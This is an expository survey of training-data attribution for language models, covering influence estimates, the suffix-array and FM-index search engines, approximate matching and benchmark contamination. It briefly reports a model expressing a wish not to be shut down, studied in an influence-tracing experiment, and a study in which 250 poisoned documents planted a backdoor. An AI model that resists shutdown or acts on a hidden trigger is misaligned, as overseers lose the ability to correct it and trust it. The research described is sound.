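# Training-data attribution infrastructure for large language models

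## What it means to trace a model's behavior to its training text

Training-data attribution is the study of which training text a language model's output or behavior depends on. A language model acquires nearly all of its abilities from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on, and the largest public corpora now contain trillions of words. When a model outputs a wrong date, a passage from a novel or a plea not to be shut down, researchers want to know which documents contributed to it.

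The oldest tracing method, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) credits Koh and Liang with adapting it to deep learning in 2017. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used the name "fact tracing" for the narrower task of tracing a model's factual claims to specific training examples. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) described influence estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released an online tool that searches several trillion words and word fragments of training text within seconds. These projects are all described as tracing and share a motive, but they measure different things.

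### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary, so the length of a corpus in tokens depends on the tokenizer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts one pass over the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an Ai2 model family, at 4 trillion tokens. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 4.6 trillion tokens in the same data using the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2.

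During training the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the next token is "1962". A model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

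The gradient lists the slope of this loss for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step computes the gradient for a batch of texts and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer is the rule that sets the size of these changes. Common optimizers keep a running estimate of how large each parameter's gradients have been, called the optimizer state. Developers also save copies of the parameters during training, known as checkpoints. The models in Pythia, a research suite that EleutherAI released in 2023, were trained for 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024).

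Training runs in stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began by pretraining their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific papers. Next came mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to help the models handle long documents. The last stage, post-training, consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a checker scores it and the next update makes successful answers more likely.

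The training stage affects where to look for the source text and whether a record of it exists. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi writes in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so anyone looking for the source of a fact usually has to search the pretraining corpus, the largest collection. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, which no corpus contains unless the developers logged it.

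### Matching, influence and provenance

People who ask where an output came from may be asking about matching, influence, or provenance. Matching means searching the training data to find whether a text occurs there, how often, and in which documents. Influence is whether the model would behave differently if its developers had trained it without that text. Provenance is the text's history: the site or book it came from, its author and license, and any processing it went through before training.

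Researchers use "attribution" and "influence" inconsistently. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reserve "attribution" for finding passages that state a fact and "influence" for finding passages that change the model's predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues use "data attribution" for what Chang and colleagues call influence. Readers therefore need to check which of the two was measured in any given study.

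OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, looks for long stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data. It searches with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. In one of their examples, an OLMo model produced the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,", and the tool listed ten documents that contain them. Ten is the most it retrieves for any stretch of text; when there are more, it picks ten at random. The match shows that the string is in the training data, but the search would miss a page that conveyed the same date in other words, such as "Seattle's tower opened in 1962".

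Influence is much harder to establish. Liu and colleagues did not measure it for this sentence, and they warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. If Ai2 deleted one of the ten pages and retrained the model, the new model would probably give the same date, because many other pages contain it. This fits what Anthropic found in its own models, where a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on an output, but any single sequence contributed very little. If Ai2 instead deleted every page that mentions both the tower and the fair, the model might lose the fact. However, Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models recalled facts even though the two entities never appeared together in the training text. The experimenters attributed this to related facts and to a tendency to guess common answers.

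The closest measurements come from Chang and colleagues, who used an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state a given fact, but worse at finding passages that raised the model's probability of stating it. Some of these influential passages contained the fact, while others only reinforced what kind of answer fits such a question or made a name more familiar. For the Space Needle, pages about other towers and other world's fairs might play that part, though this is a guess. The gap narrowed with larger models and more training tokens, so it may be smaller in today's models.

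Sindlinger and colleagues tested the same issue in a more controlled way, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with the examples containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern and another without them, then looked at which training examples influence methods ranked highest. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

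A text can also influence a response without sharing much wording with it. Anthropic examined a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared strings such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. An exact-match search would have found the smaller model's sequences but missed most of the larger model's.

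A user of OLMoTrace can open most of the pretraining documents it lists and find the address of the web page from which a crawler copied the text. The address doesn't show who wrote the text first, whether the page had permission to use it, or whether it is true. Liu and colleagues add that the documents do not count as citations or supporting evidence for the output.

Tracing a behavior to its source takes more steps when a model wrote the training text. For the mid-training of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues turned Wikipedia passages into reading-comprehension questions and used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice ones. A question about the Space Needle made this way would have at least two sources, the program that phrased it and the passage it was based on. Synthetic text is now used on a large scale, and the pretraining data of *K2-Horizon* include roughly 10 trillion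 synthetic tokens.

### What each kind of answer requires

Matching requires the training data and the text of the model's output, but not the model itself. The data must be the version the model was trained on. For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes both a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion used in training. Ettinger and colleagues made the mix by dropping the web text that their quality filters ranked lowest and repeating the best of it up to seven times. Someone who searches the pool will therefore find documents that the model never trained on, and will count a page once even if it was repeated seven times in training. The number of passes over the data also affects how often a model trains on each document. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model made one and a half passes over its pretraining data, so it trained on about half of the text twice.

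Measuring influence takes far more computation because its definition requires retraining the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Retraining without a single document would cost about the same, and the training data of OLMo 2 contain 3.2 billion documents. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such comparisons are also very sensitive to the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents.

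Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients, using a formula that requires the model's parameters and a gradient for every candidate document. Training consists largely of computing gradients, so scoring a whole corpus takes computation of the same order as one more training pass. Chang and colleagues also use the optimizer state to rescale each gradient, so that a few parameters with very large values do not dominate the rest.

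Some questions, such as whether a model could already reproduce a fact before it was trained on a certain document, also require checkpoints and the order of the training data. *Pythia* (2023) made it possible to study such questions by training every model on the same sequence of data and linking each checkpoint to the exact text seen up to that point. But *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its published checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order.

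Recording provenance takes almost no computation, but someone has to save each text's address, date, license and processing steps when it enters the corpus, because nobody can reliably recover them from the tokens afterwards. Disclosure laws have begun to require some of this record-keeping.

### Which models and corpora are open

Tracing a model's behavior to its training text requires access to that text. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, describes a fully open model as one released with its weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, code, documentation and all of its data. An open-weight model comes with little more than the finished parameters. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 fully open releases met their criterion for replicable pretraining data, but none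 of the 27 open-weight releases did. The leading commercial developers release even less. OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data behind them, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026).

The oldest suite still in wide use is Pythia. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) lists 144 intermediate checkpoints for it and 22 sources for its corpus, the Pile, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and arXiv. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) announces a newer suite of five small models with a shared recipe and 1,707 checkpoints. The table gives sizes for the main releases.

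| Release | Parameters | Pretraining data | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 14 million to 12 billion | the Pile, about 300 billion tokens | *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*; *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | OLMo 2 Mix, about 4 trillion tokens | *OLMo-Detect* |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues |
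| K2-Horizon (2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | 22 trillion tokens, shared by four of the six models | *K2-Horizon* |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size | Ai2 |

Several other projects belong on the list. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the latest version of a Swiss model family, comes with an inventory of every training dataset, including its license and a reproducible version. Stanford's Marin project has released base models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD hardware, with public data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. DCLM is a filtered web corpus rather than a model family, and Ettinger and colleagues used its baseline version to work out which topics to favor in Dolma 3.

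K2-Horizon is by far the largest of these. Its makers report that the flagship model beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model from OpenAI, on one test of tool use, although it remains weaker on expert-level science. The K2 Team offers the pretraining data for download, but for mid-training and post-training it provides only the pipelines for regenerating the data. Where those pipelines use a language model to write text, a second run may produce different sentences, so an exact-match search over the regenerated data could miss text the model was trained on.

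Outsiders can therefore reason about commercial models only by analogy from open ones. The training data for open models are available, but their size makes them hard to trace behavior to. Dolma 3 Mix is nearly forty times as large as the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched with gradients. It remains to be worked out what resources it takes to build, store and query each kind of tool at that scale, and which questions about a model's behavior justify the more demanding tools over a text search or a good record.

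## Exact-match indexes of trillion-token corpora

Searching a pretraining corpus for a string by reading it from beginning to end takes too long. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran their search engine on cloud disks that read at most 1,200 megabytes per second. At that speed, each query would take almost four hours on the 16.7 terabytes (TB) of text in DCLM-baseline. Search engines therefore first build an index, a data structure that lets them answer a query after reading a tiny part of the text. The two indexes that researchers have scaled to trillions of tokens for exact matching are the suffix array and a compressed relative of it, the FM-index.

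### The suffix array

A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. Take the word "banana", add an end mark (written # here) that sorts before every letter, and number the positions from 0. The text "banana#" has seven suffixes, and sorting them alphabetically gives this table:

| Row | Suffix | Starting position | Character before the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | 6 | a |
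| 1 | a# | 5 | n |
| 2 | ana# | 3 | n |
| 3 | anana# | 1 | b |
| 4 | banana# | 0 | # |
| 5 | na# | 4 | a |
| 6 | nana# | 2 | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. There is no need to store the suffixes themselves, since anyone who has the text and a starting position can read them off. (The last column belongs to the FM-index.)

Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same string next to each other, so a binary search can find them. If the query is "ana", the search starts at the middle row, row 3. That row begins with "ana", so the first match is either there or higher up. Row 1, "a#", sorts before "ana", so the first match must be below it. Row 2 also begins with "ana", so it is the first match. A similar search for the last match ends at row 3. The string therefore occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1.

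Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search. With 1.4 trillion rows, about 40 comparisons are enough to find either end of the block. Counting takes the same time however many matches there are, because the count is the distance between the two ends.

### Infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for trillion-token corpora to revive the n-gram language model, which predicts the next token from how often sequences of n tokens occur in a corpus. Such models normally rely on a table of counts that grows almost exponentially with n. For five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the table would take up 28 TB. A suffix array gives the count of a sequence of any length from a single index. Infini-gram's search engine, which Ai2's OLMoTrace runs on, has since found more use than its language model.

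Infini-gram indexes tokens rather than letters and stores each one as a 2-byte number, which allows a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. The suffix array has one 5-byte pointer per token, enough to address about 1.1 trillion byte positions. The text and suffix array together take 7 bytes per token. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index came to about 10 TB, and Liu and colleagues built it in about 48 hours on a single machine with 128 processor cores and 1 TB of memory.

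Memory is the bottleneck in building the index. Sorting the suffixes requires constant random access to the text, so the text has to be in memory. When it does not fit, the program splits the corpus into shards and builds a suffix array for each. To count a string, the engine searches all shards in parallel and adds up the results. After removing documents from a corpus, a user can index just those documents and subtract their counts from the old ones, without indexing the rest again.

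The index stays on disk, and an ordinary machine without a graphics processor can query it. Nearly all the query time is spent reading scattered pieces of the index, so Liu and colleagues had the engine request pieces it was likely to need soon, which made queries about five times faster. On RedPajama, split into eight shards, counting a string took about 20 milliseconds on average. Counting a 1,000-token string took no longer than counting a two-token string, because a disk delivers data in blocks of several thousand bytes and comparing a longer string rarely requires another block.

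Two small extra files record each document's starting position, source and web address. The engine can use them to trace a match to the page it came from, if the corpus builders kept the address.

Infini-gram can also search for several strings at once, which is useful for facts that connect two names. A query for "Space Needle" AND "1962" finds places where both occur close together, regardless of the words between them. By default, the two strings may be at most 100 tokens apart, and users can raise this limit to 1,000, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation of infini-gram's public query service. If one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random 50,000 of them and estimates the total. This estimate can be badly wrong for common words, and the documentation warns that a query such as "birds AND oil" may return zero.

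### The FM-index

In a suffix array, the pointers take up more space than the text. The FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini published in 2000, saves space by keeping only a small sample of the pointers and compressing the text in a form that can still be searched. Biologists have long used it to search genomes. The largest earlier application to natural language that Xu and colleagues found covered 13.4 gigabytes.

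The index is built from the last column of the table above, which contains the character before each suffix. Read from top to bottom, the column spells "annb#aa", the Burrows-Wheeler transform of "banana#". The transform is a reversible reordering of the original's characters. In long texts, it tends to put equal characters next to each other. For example, most suffixes that begin with "he " have a "t" before them.

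The search for "ana" now runs backwards, starting with the last letter.

1. The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 1 to 3. The characters before them are n, n and b, so two of the three have an "n" in front.
2. Putting that "n" in front gives two longer suffixes, and the index has to find their rows. It uses the last-to-first mapping: the first "n" in the transform belongs to the first suffix that begins with "n", the second "n" to the second such suffix, and so on. These suffixes are in rows 5 and 6.
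3. Both rows have an "a" in front. They are the second and third "a" in the transform, so they lead to the second and third suffixes that begin with "a", in rows 2 and 3. Two rows remain, so the string occurs twice.

The mapping works because suffixes that begin with the same letter are ordered by the text after that letter, and the table already lists that text in sorted order.

The index needs the starting positions only to locate matches in the text, not to search for them, and a sample of the positions is enough. Suppose it stores them for rows 0, 3 and 6 only. The match in row 3 then has a stored position, which is 1. The match in row 2 has none, but the character before it is the second "n" in the transform, which leads to row 6. Row 6 starts at position 2, so row 2 starts one place later, at position 3. Repeating such steps recovers the text one character at a time from right to left,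 so the index doesn't need a separate copy. It does need a second sample, which gives the row for some of the positions, to provide a starting point for the reconstruction.

All of this depends on quickly counting how many times a letter occurs in the first part of the transform. Xu and colleagues' engine, Infini-gram mini, stores the transform as a wavelet tree, which breaks it into rows of bits. For "annb#aa", the first row has a 0 for every "a" and a 1 for everything else: 0111100. The second row covers the remaining characters, "nnb#", with a 0 for "n" and a 1 for the rest: 0011. A third row, 01, separates "b" from "#". The three rows have 13 bits, compared with 56 for seven ordinary bytes. To count the n's among the first four characters, the engine counts the 1s in the first four places of the first row. There are three, so it then counts the 0s in the first three places of the second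 row, which gives two. Frequent characters get the shortest paths through the tree, so they take the fewest bits.

### What infini-gram mini gains and loses

Infini-gram mini stores every 32nd pointer of the suffix array and every 64th entry of the second sample. The resulting index contains the text and is 0.44 times its size. Storing fewer pointers would bring the index closer to the size of the compressed transform alone, which is 0.26 times that of the text, but each match would then take more steps to locate.

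*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first indexed 45.6 TB of text: the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three monthly releases of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and supplies most of the text in pretraining corpora. This took 49.8 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TB of memory. Since the shards are independent, 75 such machines could have finished in 19 hours. Indexing an 8.7 GB test file took 324 seconds, compared with 5,847 using an existing software library, and needed about a third of the memory. Much of the improvement came from running steps in parallel that the library carried out one at a time. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, the total had grown to 83 TB, indexed in 99 machine-days.

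Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB of text, would take 1,200 machine-days. The index would be 0.44 times the size of the text, or around 440 TB, which an institution could afford to store.

This design makes searches slower. The engine searches one character at a time, and each step can require several reads from scattered places on the disk, so search time grows with the length of the query. On DCLM-baseline, counting occurrences of a string took 0.4 seconds for 10 bytes, 2.9 seconds for 100 bytes, and 25 seconds for 1,000 bytes. Displaying a 3,000-byte passage took up to 4.5 seconds because the engine has to reconstruct it, whereas infini-gram reads the same passage straight from the disk in milliseconds. Xu and colleagues also consider searches for two strings near each other impractical with their index, since the engine would have to locate every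 match of both strings before comparing positions.

This matters for a tool that has to check every stretch of a model's answer while the user waits, or for a study with millions of queries, but not much for someone looking up a few phrases.

### How the published sizes compare

The relative index sizes in these papers are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues describe infini-gram's index as 3.5 times the size of the dataset, measured as tokenized text at 2 bytes per token. The 0.44 for infini-gram mini is relative to the raw text in bytes. Llama 2's tokenizer turns almost 4 bytes of raw text into one token, so an index 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text is only about twice the size of the raw text.

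Infini-gram and infini-gram mini both index DCLM-baseline and the Pile, so they can be compared directly from their documentation. Infini-gram's documentation lists the number of tokens in each corpus, and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists the text and index sizes. The infini-gram sizes in the table are calculated from the token counts at 7 bytes per token.

| Corpus | Tokens | Raw text | Infini-gram index | Infini-gram mini index |
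|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | 16.7 TB | 30.4 TB (1.8 times the raw text) | 7.5 TB (0.45 times) |
| Pile, training set | 383 billion | 1.31 TB | 2.7 TB (2.1 times) | 0.59 TB (0.45 times) |

Infini-gram mini therefore needs between a quarter and a fifth of the space. Published estimates of the saving are much larger. Xu and colleagues put their index at 7% of the size of a canonical suffix array, and in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, Liu (2025), a co-author of both engines, writes that infini-gram mini needs 12 times less storage than infini-gram. The 7% seems to assume a suffix array with a pointer for every byte. With five bytes of pointer for each byte of text, such an index and its text take up six times the size of the raw text, and infini-gram mini's 0.44 times is about 7% of that. But infini-gram has a pointer for every token, so its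 index is much smaller. The factor of 12 implies a saving similar to the 7% figure and is also hard to reconcile with the sizes in the documentation.

### What exact matching misses

A search that finds nothing rules out only one exact sequence of characters, and a small difference in spelling can greatly change the count. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) reports 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist" in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value. The same corpus contains "olympic gold medalist", without the s, 95,816 times and "olympic gold medallist", with the British spelling, 22,506 times. Searching only for the first phrase would miss more than 99% of these occurrences.

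Infini-gram indexes tokens, so it finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. A query for "a" therefore counts the word "a" and not the letter. A tokenizer may also encode the same word as different tokens after a space and after an opening quotation mark, so a search for one form misses the other. Infini-gram mini avoids this by indexing bytes, and its queries can begin or end in the middle of a word. They are still case-sensitive, and an extra comma or line break prevents a match.

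Neither engine can find translations or paraphrases like the one in the Space Needle example. For behavior that has no fixed wording, such as a plea not to be shut down, it may be unclear what string to search for.

### Approximate search

SoftMatcha 2 is the most developed attempt to relax exact matching at this scale. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts, and searches for sequences whose words are similar to those in the query, in the same order. It can also skip or insert words. The penalty for skipping a word is small for "the" and larger for more informative words.

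To compare two phrases of equal length, the engine takes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between the vectors of each pair of words, which is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. It combines them as

$$1 - \log_\beta\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta = 10^4.$$

The result is close to the lowest word similarity, with a small deduction for the other differences. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Taking only the minimum would ignore the plural, and summing the penalties would penalize two moderate differences more than one that changes the meaning.

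A ten-word query with twenty plausible substitutes for each word has trillions of possible variants, and a suffix array can look up only one at a time. Hardly any of these variants occur in the corpus, so the engine built by Yoneda and colleagues discards candidates as it assembles them. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" and drops those that are not in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", drops the pairs that do not occur, and repeats the process for "medal". With this and two further shortcuts, the number of lookups grew by an average factor of 2.3 for each word in the query, compared with 5.2 without them. If those rates hold over ten words, the shortcuts reduce the number of lookups by a factor of about 3,000.

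Yoneda and colleagues also made each lookup faster. The index contains every sequence of 12 tokens in the corpus in sorted order, and a thinned-out copy in memory shows which part of the disk to read, so each lookup needs only one disk access. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact lookups finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine, and 95% of approximate searches finished within 278 milliseconds. The predecessor, *SoftMatcha* (2025), kept a list of positions for every word and could not handle more than 50 billion tokens in their tests.

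SoftMatcha 2 needs a machine with 1 TB of memory and 30 TB of fast disks to reach this speed. Its index of FineWeb-Edu, which has 6.7 TB of raw text, takes up 21.6 TB, or 3.2 times the text. Infini-gram's index of the same corpus takes up 9.9 TB, not counting the raw text. Build times were similar, at 54 hours for SoftMatcha 2 and 61 for infini-gram. Infini-gram mini took 22 hours to index a fifth of the corpus and ran out of time on the full corpus.

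SoftMatcha 2's approximate search helps more with finding paraphrases than with finding copied text. Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 test questions from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 as present in the corpus, and approximate matching flagged another 36. They read these 36 by hand and found 29 real matches. Of those, 18 had small changes such as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. So exact matching already finds most of the copied text that SoftMatcha 2 can find. In a test of recognizing paraphrases, SoftMatcha 2 scored 84.3 and infini-gram scored 65.5. But BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and ignores word order, scored 82.8.

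Approximate matches can also mean something different from the query, even its opposite, because the vectors measure how words are used, and opposites are often used in the same way. A search for "olympics gold medalist" returns silver medalists at 85% similarity. In the French corpus, a search for the sentence "I eat meat" returns a phrase meaning "does not eat meat" at 70%. A user would have to read the approximate matches before counting them as evidence that the corpus states a fact.

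The engine compares words one by one, so it cannot match "U.S." to "United States", and it would probably also miss the page that calls the Space Needle "Seattle's tower". Queries are limited to 12 tokens because the index grows in proportion to the limit. Yoneda and colleagues tested seven languages, but each had its own corpus and word vectors, so the setup does not link an English sentence to its translation.

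Searching by the meaning of a whole passage, rather than a word, requires a vector for each passage. A language model computes these vectors for the entire corpus, and the engine returns the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the query. Researchers disagree about whether this works for a whole pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues argue that computation, storage and query time make vector indexes hard to scale up, while Yoneda and colleagues classify them as fast enough for a trillion tokens but say that the matches they find are coarsely similar in topic. The two views are compatible because the difficulty depends on the size of the passages. One vector of 768 numbers, at 2 bytes each, for every document in DCLM-baseline would take up 4.5 TB, less than infini-gram mini's index. A vector for every 100 tokens, fine enough to single out a statement, would bring the total to 67 TB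 before compression, and a model would have to process the entire corpus to produce the vectors. Vector search also returns the nearest passages whether or not they are relevant, so it cannot count matches or show that something is absent.

### Which indexes the public can search

Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 built infini-gram and let anyone query its indexes online for free. In June 2026 the service offered 13 indexes. The largest cover the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMoE and include the post-training data of particular models. Others cover DCLM-baseline, Dolma 1.7, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, and the rest cover small samples and validation sets. A web page on Hugging Face lets people query the indexes without writing code.

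Infini-gram mini has a similar service. In July 2026 it covered the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the seven monthly releases of Common Crawl from January to July 2025. The project also offers the index files for download, about 37 TB for 83 TB of text, so a laboratory with enough disks can run the searches itself, which is useful for confidential queries such as the questions of an unpublished test. Yoneda and colleagues have released the source code for SoftMatcha 2 and a demonstration that covers corpora of up to hundreds of billions of tokens, but not the full 1.4 trillion used in their experiments.

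These services change over time. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) lists a new index of Dolma 1.7 in June 2024 and the withdrawal of the Dolma 1.6 index nine days later. A researcher who publishes a count should therefore name the index and the date, and may need a copy of the index to reproduce the count later.

The more serious gap is the lack of indexes for newer models' training data. The June 2026 list had no index of Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining data of Olmo 3, and neither service listed the data of K2-Horizon or Apertus. The data are public, so anyone can build the missing indexes. At 7 bytes per token, an infini-gram index of Dolma 3 Mix would take up about 42 TB, and one machine could build it in about nine days at the speed Liu and colleagues reported for RedPajama.

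## What text search shows about a corpus and about a model's output

For years, developers of web-scale training corpora published how they collected the text but not what it contained. A search engine over the corpus can show what is in it. It can also show whether a sentence that a model wrote appears in the training data, although interpreting a match is harder.

### Surveys of whole corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same sixteen analyses on ten English corpora totaling about 35 TB. Their software has two basic operations, counting and searching.

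To count something, a program has to read the whole corpus once. Elazar and colleagues used map-reduce, in which many processors each tally one part of the corpus and a final step adds up the tallies. This is easy when the tally is short, such as the number of documents from each website. Finding duplicates is harder, because the program has to compare every document with all the others, and just holding the text of C4, an early web corpus, in memory would take more than 800 GB. The researchers therefore replaced each document with a hash, a short number calculated from its text, and looked for hashes that occurred more than once. Two different documents can have the same hash, but a second run with a different random seed gave identical counts.

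To search the corpora, they loaded them into Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine. It keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. Xu and colleagues put its size at about twice that of the text, or more than four times that of an infini-gram mini index.

The survey found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates, as were about half of the image captions in LAION-2B-en. In the Pile the share was over 60%, mainly because its developers had deliberately repeated some sources. C4's developers had removed all exact duplicates, but near-duplicates remained. Elazar and colleagues noticed these because unusually many documents had exactly the same length. One batch came from a reverse phone lookup site with a separate page for every number. A row of ten question marks also appeared 9 million times in C4.

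The corpora differed widely in where their text came from. No website supplied more than 0.05% of C4, while arxiv.org supplied over 12% of RedPajama.

Elazar and colleagues searched for personal data using patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They estimated that mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They read 100 random matches of each kind to check how many were real. In mC4-en, 92% of the email matches and 66% of the phone number matches were real. In LAION-2B-en, only 7% of the phone number matches were real, so a raw count of matches can be far too high. Estimates of toxic language varied with both the method and the corpus. Across the corpora, a classifier flagged 1% to 16.5% of documents, and a taxonomy of toxic language flagged 0.01% to 16.6%.

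Developers have since dealt with some of these faults. Ai2 built its Dolma corpus while the survey was under way, and the results helped it find noisy text and bugs in its deduplication program. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Ai2 as saying that Dolma 3 went through extensive deduplication and quality filtering. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists duplodocus, which removes near-duplicates, and decon, which removes test questions, among the tools released with Olmo 3.

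Repeated text still affects newer models. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had three fully open models, including Olmo 3 32B, generate text without a prompt. In three of the four pairs of model and corpus, the models reproduced at least as much training text as when they were given the opening of a training document. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licenses, code and templates.

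A survey also finds only what its designers thought to look for. Willison mentions an Anthropic study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular phrase, in a large model. He argues that this makes open training data more valuable, because outsiders can audit it. But 250 documents would hardly affect statistics on billions, and a text search would find them only if the searcher had some idea of the phrase.

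### Test questions in training data

Developers judge models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the training data contains the questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination, a model can score well from memory.

Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for examples from 82 test sets. They counted an example as contaminated if all the parts of its input occurred in the same document. This gives an upper limit on contamination, since the parts may occur together by chance. They did not find 67 of the sets in the corpora. The other 15 included well-known tests, and RedPajama contained more than half the examples from eight of them, including every example from COPA, a test of causal reasoning.

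Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise on much larger corpora with infini-gram mini. They took 24 benchmarks and sampled up to 1,000 entries from each. For most benchmarks they searched for the question. For reading tests they searched for the passage that comes before it. They cut each entry into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and looked up each piece in the corpus. The score of an entry is the share of its pieces that occur at least once:

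$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{number of pieces}}.$$

An entry is clean if the corpus contains less than 20% of its pieces, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. A question with 40 pieces is dirty if the corpus contains 32 of them, even if the other eight differ only because someone changed a name. The table gives the percentage of dirty entries for some of the benchmarks.

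| Benchmark | Subject | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD | reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
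| LiveCodeBench | programming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix has slightly different figures for a few benchmarks, such as 7.6% for GSM8K in the January crawl. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its 10% amounts to three questions.

DCLM-baseline has the highest contamination rates for the older tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its size and to its contents, which are good text selected from ten years of crawls, whereas the January release is a single unfiltered crawl. Newer tests are less contaminated, but their contamination increases over time. The three AIME questions were on a website that publishes old exams, and a blog post had printed a sample question from GPQA. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a Hugging Face dataset that paired the questions with deliberately wrong solutions.

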